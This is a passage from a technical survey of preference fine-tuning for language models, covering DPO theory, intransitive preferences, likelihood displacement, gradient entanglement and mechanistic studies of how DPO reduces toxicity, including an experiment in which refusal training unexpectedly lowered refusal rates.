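For large networks, the approximation is only guaranteed to be accurate above some minimum value of $\beta$, which Gopalan and colleagues do not compute for any language model. That minimum depends on how steep and how curved the log-probabilities can be as functions of the parameters, and both steepness and curvature add up over a response of several hundred tokens. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with 90% agreement among raters requires a margin of 22 nats, which is a large change in output. A network might still behave almost linearly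 if a tiny change to its billions of parameters produces that margin. One could test this by comparing the linear prediction of the change in each log-probability with the actual change after training.

One step of the proof also fails for such networks without an extra condition. The step goes from bounded implicit rewards to the claim that the parameters move a distance of order $1/\beta$. This follows only if every movement of the parameters changes some output by a minimum amount. But rescaling two attention matrices in opposite directions, as described in the previous section, changes no output. Considering only the nearest parameter setting with the same outputs might repair the argument.

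It is also hard to say when a policy class is limited. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt–response pairs, but usually far more than there are training pairs. A large network may be able to match almost any set of margins on its training data, in which case it can avoid the trade-off from the three-response example on those pairs. The limit then affects only the model's behaviour on other responses, for which the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons but a real dataset has none.

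The theorem applies more directly when developers train few parameters on many pairs. In tests on smaller models, Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable transformer blocks from 25% to 100%, and also trained only the last block or a rank-4 LoRA adapter in it. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters, with little gain beyond 75%. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two smallest settings. These results fit the theory, but freezing parameters also changes the path training takes, so limited capacity is not the only possible explanation.

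### Preferences that fit no score

In all the examples so far, some reward function explains the preferences, and a sufficiently large policy class could express it. Wills and colleagues study preferences for which no such function exists. Let $f(y, y')$ be the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley–Terry model requires $f(y, y') = s(y) - s(y')$ for some score $s$, and this is possible exactly when, for any three responses,

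$$f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0$$

If scores exist, they cancel in this sum. Conversely, if the sum is always zero, we can pick any response $C$ and define $s(y) = f(y, C)$. The condition then gives $f(A, B) = s(A) - s(B)$.

A cycle is the clearest violation. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A. Each log-odds is then about 1, and the sum is about 3. A cycle can occur even if every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

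For any scores, the three gaps around the cycle add up to zero. The expected loss on each pair is the same convex function of its gap, so if all pairs are compared equally often, the average loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero. The best possible DPO loss is therefore $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the value at the start of training. A predictor that could assign each pair its own log-odds would reach 0.582. A larger network would not get below $\ln 2$, and neither would two-stage RLHF, because its reward model also gives each response a single score.

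Here too, the fitted scores depend on how often raters compare each pair. If they never compare A with C, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the remaining data perfectly. The model predicts that 88% of raters prefer A to C, but 73% prefer C.

Preferences with a consistent order can also violate the condition. In the first section's example, 73% of raters preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. These preferences imply the order A, B, C, but the sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. With equal counts for each pair, the best scores are about 0.68 apart for neighbours and 1.37 apart for A and C, which gives predicted preferences of 66%, 66% and 80%. Every pair is in the right order, and the loss is 0.593, which is 0.011 above the 0.582 that unrestricted predictions could attain. Failing the triangle condition can therefore be almost harmless, as it is here, or prevent learning altogether, as it did for the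 cycle, where the excess was 0.111.

Wills and colleagues measure the violation with the triangle-curl, the average of the squared triangle sum over three randomly drawn responses. If the score class is large enough, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. This bound is fairly tight in both examples when the three responses are equally likely. For the cycle, the triangle-curl is 2, so the bound is 0.083, compared with an actual excess of 0.074. For the consistent order, the bound is 0.009 and the excess is 0.007. These excesses are a third lower than those in the previous paragraph because independent draws pair a response with itself a third of the time. If scores and preference probabilities stay within fixed limits, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, which no increase in capacity can remove.

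The inequality from the first section adds the errors that come from a finite network and a finite sample. If training reaches the exact minimum and scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ the excess loss is at most

$$\underbrace{c\,(L N)^{-4s/d}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}}_{\text{structural}} + \underbrace{8\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{estimation}}$$

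$L$ and $N$ set the depth and width of the network, $d$ is its input dimension, and $s$, which is at most 1, describes how smooth the target score is. $\mathcal{I}$ is the triangle-curl, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the network can fit random labels on $n$ pairs, and $M = \ln(1 + e^{2B})$. A larger network reduces the approximation error but can raise the estimation error.

This bound gives very little practical guidance for inputs as large as a language model's. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $s = 1$, halving the approximation term requires multiplying $LN$ by $2^{250}$. With scores up to 5, 60,000 pairs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the last term alone is about 0.11, as large as the cycle's entire excess loss.

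## Gradient analyses and the experiments that test them

Training follows gradients from the reference model rather than jumping to the minimum of the loss, so even a model with ample capacity can reach a result its developers did not want. The best-documented case is likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses lose probability while the loss falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the effect extends to test pairs the model has never seen.

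### The dispute over capacity

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of displacement. According to Razin and colleagues, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) attributed it to limited model capacity, training on many examples at once and pairs of similar responses. If capacity were the cause, no setting of the parameters could make the dispreferred responses less likely without also making the preferred ones less likely. Other researchers blamed responses with several tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO.

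Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these conditions is necessary for displacement. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single tokens as the preferred and dispreferred answers. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

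| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
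| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, did little harm because the probability went to tokens such as "yes" without a capital or "Yes" after a space, so a user would have seen almost the same answer. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" and became more likely to answer "Yes".

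A capacity limit cannot explain these results. An 8-billion-parameter model can give "Yes" a high probability on one prompt, because it did so before DPO began. The effect also appeared in base models without the supervised stage, and with IPO instead of DPO. But an experiment on one prompt cannot rule out that capacity contributes when developers train few parameters on many pairs.

Razin and colleagues prove that, when responses are one token long, training on other pairs can lower a preferred token's probability. This happens when the token is the dispreferred one in another pair. It can also happen when the token doesn't appear in the other pair, as long as the model already gives that pair's preferred token a higher probability than its dispreferred one.

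### The theorem for one-token responses

To explain the experiment, Razin and colleagues calculate how fast the preferred token's log-probability changes during training with very small steps. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the current probabilities of the two tokens, $w_+$ and $w_-$ their unembedding vectors, and $h$ the hidden state after the prompt. For DPO, write $\kappa = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$. Then

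$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_+ = \kappa\Big[N - (1-p_+ + p_-)\; w_+\!\cdot w_- \;-\; \sum_{z} p_z\; w_z\cdot(w_+ - w_-)\Big]$$

$$N = (1-p_+)\,\|w_+\|^2 + p_-\,\|w_-\|^2 + (1-p_+ + p_-)\,\|h\|^2$$

where the sum runs over all other tokens $z$. The factor $\kappa$ is positive and only sets the speed. $N$ is never negative, so it pushes the preferred token up.

The term with $w_+ \cdot w_-$ pushes the preferred token down when the two tokens have similar unembedding vectors. The sum pushes it down when other tokens' unembedding vectors point along $w_+ - w_-$, the direction in which training moves the hidden state. Likely tokens count for more in this sum. The tokens whose vectors have the largest inner products with $w_+ - w_-$ gain most.

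A small example reproduces the "No" over "Never" result. Suppose the unembedding vectors are $(-1, 1)$ for "No", $(-2, 0)$ for "Never" and $(2, 0)$ for "Yes", so that the first coordinate runs roughly from negation to affirmation. The output layer is frozen, which removes the $\|h\|^2$ term, and $\beta = 0.1$. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is $(1, 1)$, so gradient descent moves the hidden state in that direction.

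| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| (1, 4) | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.598 |
| (2, 5) | 0.27 | 0.0002 | 0.73 | 0.513 |
| (3, 6) | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.95 | 0.437 |

Each step lowers the score of "Never" by 2, raises the score of "Yes" by 2, and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from it means moving towards "Yes".

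The theorem assumes that training can adjust each hidden state directly, a simplification called the unconstrained features model. In a real network, changing the hidden state after one text usually changes the hidden states after other texts too. The theorem also describes only the change at a single moment in training. Its value therefore depends on whether it predicts what happens in real models.

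### Longer responses and the CHES score

For responses with several tokens, the theorem gains terms that compare hidden states. The preferred response tends to fall when its hidden states have large inner products with those of the dispreferred response, and to rise when they have large inner products with one another. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice. They set all of them to 1 and obtained the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

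$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden states that predict each token of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A higher score should mean more displacement.

To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took a subset of 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained models on each subset separately with DPO. Each step up in score from one subset to the next brought more displacement. The log-probability of preferred responses fell sharply with the highest-scoring subset and rose somewhat with the lowest. Results were similar with the AlpacaFarm dataset and with IPO.

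Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of the last hidden states, did not predict displacement. Earlier work had linked displacement to edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other.

Response length complicates this result because the score rises with the length of the dispreferred response. This happens because nearly all hidden states in current models point in broadly similar directions. In Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the two responses' hidden states were positive. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 would have a score of $100 \times 150 - 100^2 = 5{,}000$. With the lengths reversed, the score would be −7,500.

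Razin and colleagues noticed the pattern in their high-scoring pairs. A small, uniform drop in token log-probabilities lowers the loss on pairs with a longer dispreferred response, so length could cause displacement even when the two responses have no similarity in content. Ranking the pairs by length difference alone would have been an informative comparison. For their next experiment, they divided the sums by the response lengths, which gives both pairs in this example a score of zero.

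The theory behind CHES also assumes a trainable output layer, because the inner products between hidden states come from updates to that layer. If the output layer is frozen, as in many LoRA runs, these terms disappear from the simplified model. Shared weights in the rest of the network could still couple the two responses in a similar way, but the theorem does not cover that effect.

### A model trained only to refuse

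In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the chat models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests. To create the training pairs, each model wrote two responses to each unsafe request from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other responses. When both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model chose the better one.

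After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models refused most requests before training, so for over 70% of prompts both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training lowered one refusal relative to the other, and probability moved from refusals to compliance, much as it moved from "No" to "Yes" in the one-token experiment.

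They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on this set raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. A separate set of human-labelled responses from many models also avoided the problem.

The filter's success supports the similarity explanation, but a run on a random 5% of the pairs would show how much of the gain came from training on less data. Discarding every pair with two refusals or two compliant answers might also work, because pairs with one of each tended to have low CHES scores. The judge's labels already identify same-type pairs in this task, so developers would not need to compute hidden states. CHES would be more useful for general instructions, where no simple label separates similar from dissimilar answers, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves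 performance there.

They don't claim that displacement is usually harmful. It may often be benign in ordinary instruction following, since many successful models have gone through DPO. Damage is more likely in mathematics, because few answers to a problem are correct and nearly any displacement favours wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

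### Gradient entanglement

Razin and colleagues' theorem works out one inner product for a simplified network. The condition on this inner product holds more generally. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities and approximate the effect of one small DPO step on a single pair:

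$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+) \approx C\big(\|g_+\|^2 - g_+\!\cdot g_-\big), \qquad \Delta \ln \pi(y^-) \approx C\big(g_+\!\cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2\big)$$

$C$ is the step size times $\kappa$. Each change depends on both gradients, and Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The margin grows by $C\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step always improves the pair. But the preferred response gains probability only if

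$$g_+ \cdot g_- \leq \|g_+\|^2$$

and the dispreferred response loses probability only if $g_+ \cdot g_- \leq \|g_-\|^2$.

Suppose $g_+$ has length 1, $g_-$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. The preferred response changes by $-0.6C$ and the dispreferred one by $-2.4C$, so both fall while the margin grows by $1.8C$. If the lengths were swapped, both responses would gain probability. If the lengths were equal, the preferred response could not lose probability and the dispreferred one could not gain it, however similar the gradients were. Displacement on a single pair therefore requires similar directions and a larger gradient for the dispreferred response, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often observed.

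DPO can move log-probabilities in different directions in models trained on the same data. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, it raised the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses in one Mistral 7B run and lowered both in a Llama-3 8B run. The margin between them grew in both runs. Raising both is also a failure if developers want to make a bad response rarer, though researchers discuss it less.

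Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trace the similarity of gradients to the tokens that both responses share. They consider two responses that differ in a single word in the middle. The words before the differing word cancel in the margin, and the preferred token gains probability at the differing word. After that, the responses use the same tokens in slightly different contexts, and the preferred response can lose probability at each of them.

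Suppose, for example, that the two competing words each have a probability of 0.5, and that an update to the scores in one context carries over fully to the other. The preferred word then gains one unit of log-probability, measured in multiples of $C$. Suppose also that each later word is a choice between two tokens, and that the correct token has a probability of 0.6 in the preferred response and 0.3 in the dispreferred one. The preferred response then loses 0.24 units at each later word, so over five such words it loses 1.2 units, which is more than it gained at the preferred word.

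A test in which GPT-2 small labelled tweets as positive or negative matched the expected order. When each response was a single word, the log-probability of the correct response rose. When both responses shared a short ending, such as "sentiment", it fell, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in somewhat opposite directions, while those for the shared words were closely aligned.

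However, in the runs with shared endings, the preferred responses lost probability even though the measured gradients satisfied the inequality. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The inequality also describes a step on one pair, whereas in a real run, training on the other pairs also changes a response's log-probability. The experiment supports the claim that shared tokens make displacement worse, but not the exact threshold.

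### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on what happens when training lowers a response's probability. At a single position with a fixed hidden state, a gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. Tokens that are already likely therefore gain most, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

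The table shows one large step, with a step size of 5 on the scores. In the third column, the step only pushes the dispreferred token D down. In the last column, it also pushes the preferred token B up, as DPO does.

| Token | Before | D pushed down | D pushed down and B pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| B (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| D (dispreferred) | 0.01 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

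When the step only pushes D down, A gains 29 percentage points. D started with only 1% of the probability, so most of that gain comes from B and C. The model now gives much more probability to the answer it already favoured, although no label supports that answer.

Razin and colleagues base an objection on the last column. Because both tokens follow the same text, the probability-weighted terms cancel, and the step only raises B's score and lowers D's. They prove that in this setting, with one prompt, one-token responses and a fixed hidden state, the preferred token never loses probability. The formula from their main theorem agrees, since with $h$ fixed only the $\|h\|^2$ term remains, and it cannot be negative. The squeezing effect therefore cannot explain the fall of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, which requires the hidden state to change.

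The objection is weaker for long responses, because the terms no longer cancel once the two responses diverge. Pushing down each dispreferred token can squeeze the distribution at that token's position, and shared weights can spread this effect to other texts. Ren and Sutherland found that long DPO runs on ordinary data made even desired responses less likely and moved probability towards the response that greedy decoding produces.

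*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in runs of Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data. Probability concentrated on high-confidence outputs, while the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses both fell. The fall was largest for responses that were already improbable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still bases its theory on fixed features, on the grounds that squeezing in this simple model resembles what happens in language models. This is a reasonable way to study the downward push alone, but the cancellation proved by Razin and colleagues limits what it can explain about the full DPO step.

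### Faster suppression and the fading gradient weight

In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), Feng, Qin and colleagues argue that the DPO loss lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. One can see this by writing the loss in terms of $x_+$ and $x_-$, the ratios of each response's current probability to its probability under the reference model:

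$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_+} = -\frac{\kappa}{x_+}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_-} = \frac{\kappa}{x_-}$$

The second derivative is larger than the first by a factor of $x_+/x_- = e^{m_\theta}$, or about 22,000 at a margin of 10.

But training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. If we differentiate the loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses instead, the derivatives are $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, which are equal in size at every margin. So the loss formula alone doesn't determine which response will move faster. That also depends on $g_+$ and $g_-$, the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A token's gradient is almost zero when its probability is near 1 and large when the token is improbable. As training makes the dispreferred response less likely, its gradient therefore tends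 to grow, and each step then moves it further than the preferred response. The dispreferred response does fall faster in many runs, but this is due to the softmax and the network as much as to the loss.

The fading weight in $\kappa$ should counteract this, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it halves only when the margin reaches 11 nats. By then, the dispreferred response's probability relative to the preferred one may have fallen by a factor of 60,000. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) identifies this slow fading as the source of squeezing in models that take images as well as text. When the dispreferred response is an "easy negative", the loss on the pair is already small, but the weight often doesn't fall enough to suppress the large gradient from that response.

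For badly misranked pairs, whose order flips only at a very low loss, the weight instead fades too soon. To estimate the delay, suppose the gradients for a pair stay constant, so that only $\kappa$ changes. The scaled margin $u = \beta m_\theta$ then follows

$$u + e^{u} - 1 = kt$$

for some constant $k$, where $t$ is training time. At $\beta = 0.1$, correcting a pair that the reference model misranks by 50 nats ($u = 5$) therefore takes about 56 times as long as correcting one misranked by 10 nats ($u = 1$). The weight is thus too large to prevent oversuppression on some pairs and too small to finish the work on others.

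### Changing the loss or the step

The most common remedy for displacement is to add a supervised term, $-\lambda \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, to the loss. Razin and colleagues prove that this adds $\lambda\|g_+\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 2, displacement stops once $\lambda$ reaches $0.6\kappa$, which is 0.03 at the start of training when $\beta = 0.1$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that four losses with an explicit term of this kind consistently raised the preferred responses' log-probabilities.

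The supervised term trains the model to imitate every preferred response, whether or not it is a good one. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. Some pairs in that experiment contained two compliant answers, so the supervised term would have trained the model to comply when it should have refused. DPO's weight also shrinks as the margin grows, while the supervised term's weight $\lambda$ stays constant, so late in a run the model mostly learns to copy the preferred responses in the dataset.

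*DPO-Shift* instead multiplies the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, so training pushes that response down less. In the same example, the preferred response changes by $C(1 - 1.6f)$, so it stops falling at $f = 0.625$. The margin then grows by $0.9C$ per step instead of $1.8C$, and at $f = 0.25$ it would not grow. The right factor depends on the gradients, which differ between pairs and change during training, so one fixed value will correct too little for some pairs and more than necessary for others.

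*ACPO* (2026) compares DPO-Shift with DPO, IPO and its own method on a vision-language model. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000. DPO-Shift reduced this decline, but its reward gain levelled off at about half of ACPO's. All three DPO-based methods reached final margins of about 27, so developers looking only at the margin would have seen almost no difference between them.

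Some papers use the term displacement more loosely than Razin and colleagues, who define it as preferred responses becoming less probable than they were at the start of training. In this comparison, the preferred reward under DPO ended at about +2 and the dispreferred reward at about −25. If training started from the reference model, as is usual, a reward of +2 means that the preferred responses were still more probable than before DPO, although they had lost part of an early gain. The comparison is useful evidence about how the methods allocate a given margin, but not about whether they prevent displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

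Bilevel training would keep the supervised loss at its minimum (the inner problem) and increase the margin only among the parameter settings that achieve this minimum (the outer problem), so developers wouldn't need to choose $\lambda$. But if the data has one preferred response per prompt, a model that fits it perfectly gives that response all the probability, and the preference can no longer affect what the model writes for that prompt. Solving the nested problem also takes more computation than an ordinary gradient step, so a practical version could only approximate it.

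Yuan, Zeng and colleagues propose changing the step instead of the loss. They divide $g_+$ and $g_-$ by their lengths before subtracting. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by about $C\|g_+\|(1 - \cos\phi)$ and that of the dispreferred response by about $-C\|g_-\|(1 - \cos\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. To first order, the step makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely on any single pair. In the example, the changes are $+0.2C$ and $-0.4C$.

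The guarantee covers only the pair that supplied the gradients, and the changes become very small when the gradients are nearly parallel. Training also requires computing the two gradients separately for every pair. A second proposal trains only on the tokens that distinguish the responses, such as "positive" and "negative" in the GPT-2 test. This requires a reliable way to find those tokens in long free-form answers.

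Work from 2026 has added more remedies. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with other measures of distance. The sharpness-aware method favours settings where small changes to the token scores do not raise the loss much. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* applies a separate method to pairs with small margins and can combine it with a loss such as SimPO. That paper's overview says only that similar pairs "might contribute more than others" to displacement, so researchers have not settled the cause.

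### Fresh samples from the current model

Developers can also keep the same loss but replace the stored pairs with responses sampled from the current model. This might help because of how the softmax redistributes probability. In the squeezing example, D was so unlikely that it had almost no probability to give up. If the dispreferred token is instead A, which the model would choose 60% of the time, the same step lowers A to 5% and raises B from 30% to 85%, while C stays at about 9%. B's gain then comes from A, the response that training is meant to suppress.

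*ExPO* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a softmax with independent scores. The size of each change is proportional to the product of the original probabilities, so updates to likely responses have more effect. The paper therefore warns that lowering the probability of responses does not teach a model to answer correctly unless the correct answer is already probable. If the model almost never solves a problem, fresh sampling yields only wrong answers to compare, and making one less likely mostly makes the others more likely. Ren and Sutherland also use their analysis to explain the benefits of training on the model's own samples.

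Pairs sampled from the model being trained can still be too similar, however. Razin and colleagues sampled the pairs in the refusal experiment from the models they trained, and Llama's refusal rate still fell by more than half. When a model usually refuses, both responses in a pair will usually be refusals. Sampling again during training might have corrected the fall, because newly compliant answers would have entered the data as dispreferred responses, but the experiment used one fixed set. The developer therefore needs pairs that are likely under the current model but differ in the behaviour being trained.

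### Optimisation failure or objective mismatch?

Displacement happens during gradient training, but under the strict definition it is an optimisation failure only if training does not reach a setting with lower loss. In the "No" over "Never" example, training moved the hidden state from $(0, 3)$ to $(3, 6)$ and reached a loss of 0.437. The hidden state $(0, 9)$ gives exactly the same loss, but there "No" has a probability above 99.9%, compared with 5% at $(3, 6)$. Because both settings lie within the policy class and have the same loss, this is an objective mismatch.

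Training ended at the worse of the two settings because gradient descent moves the hidden state in the direction that increases the margin fastest, regardless of the effect on "Yes". The hidden state moves 4.2 units to reach $(3, 6)$ and would have to move 6 units to reach $(0, 9)$. A different optimiser or step rule might have ended at the better setting, which has the same loss.

Entanglement and squeezing are objective mismatches in the same sense as long as the margin keeps growing. Faster suppression of the rejected response is one too, because lowering its log-probability reduces the loss as much as raising the preferred response's by the same amount. Slow progress caused by the shrinking gradient weight is an optimisation failure in the strict sense if the model could reach a lower loss but the run ends first. Conflict between pairs, where a step that improves one pair reduces the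 margin on another, is harder to classify. It could be a capacity limit if no parameter setting fits both pairs, or an optimisation failure if one does.

Developers can fix an unfinished run with more training steps or a better learning rate. In the "No" over "Never" example, however, each further step along the same path lowers the loss and makes the wrong answer more likely.

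## What inspection of trained models shows about the edits that training makes

Because the equations for gradient steps do not specify which of the many possible edits a real training run makes, researchers compare a model's weights and hidden states before and after preference training, or change one internal part at a time and observe the output.

### Toxic vectors that survive DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They built 24,576 preference pairs from continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was the model's own, and the dispreferred one came from the same model steered towards toxicity. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

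They looked for the source of the toxicity in the MLP blocks, the feed-forward parts of each layer. Such a block turns an incoming hidden state $x$ into a weighted sum of fixed value vectors $v_i$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

The activation $m_i$ measures how strongly the current text triggers a vector, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Some value vectors raise the scores of insults and swear words. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a hidden state's inner product with one learned direction. The probe identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and they selected the 128 value vectors closest to its direction.

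DPO lowered toxicity but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Every parameter vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The activations of the toxic vectors fell because small changes across many layers moved the hidden states away from the regions that trigger them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They supported this by reactivating the vectors, which brought the toxic behaviour back.

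Tiny changes can have this effect because there are so many of them. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each, or 98,304 in total. If each one lowered a swear word's score by 0.00005 relative to a competing word, the changes would add up to 4.9 nats, cutting the swear word's odds against that word by a factor of more than 130. A much smaller shift is often enough to change the output of greedy decoding. After "You are such a piece of", the original model's most probable next word was an expletive. After DPO it was "work", and the expletive was still third.

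### A later test on four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. The value vectors before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. They used activation patching to test whether the lower activations of toxic neurons (a neuron here is one term of the MLP sum) explain the drop in toxicity. This meant running the original model with the activations of selected neurons set to their average values after DPO.

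| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and only 2% to 16% in the other models. The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across nearly all MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted their output away from the toxic direction, while the remainder shifted towards it.

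DPO can reduce a neuron's contribution to toxicity even when the neuron's value vector points away from toxicity. Suppose the vector has a projection of −2 on the probe direction and the neuron's activation is −0.10. The neuron then contributes +0.20 to toxicity, and if DPO raises the activation to −0.05, the contribution halves to +0.10. Yang, Sondej and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether the vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. The earlier explanation covered only the group with toxic vectors and positive activations.

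Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction in Llama and Gemma. However, the groups contain only neurons that shifted toward lower toxicity, so patching leaves out the half that shifted the other way and produces a different model from DPO's. In GPT-2, for example, a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.193 to 0.170 after patching, but was 0.195 after DPO.

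Toxic vectors also stay in place after DPO in larger models, but the idea that DPO works mainly by reducing their activation has not held up. Lee and colleagues had already described the weight changes as spread across the layers, and the later experiment shows that the neurons responsible for the lower toxicity are also widely distributed.

### Reading preferences out of hidden states

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, studied more general preferences. They compared six methods on three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Four of the methods are new here:

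- PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF.
- GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt relative to one another.
- KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning.

All six methods trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, using versions of UltraFeedback.

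For each model, Sinha and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for the two responses in each pair, and trained a probe to predict from it which response was preferred. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer, followed by the model's average score on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to a set of questions.

| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
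|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% / 4.84 | 84.4% / 6.33 | 89.0% / 7.35 |
| DPO | 76.7% / 4.70 | 80.3% / 6.45 | 84.7% / 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9% / 4.70 | 78.6% / 2.12 | 85.4% / 5.41 |
| PPO | 76.6% / 4.94 | 84.7% / 6.23 | 89.0% / 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6% / 4.59 | 84.6% / 6.62 | 89.1% / 7.33 |
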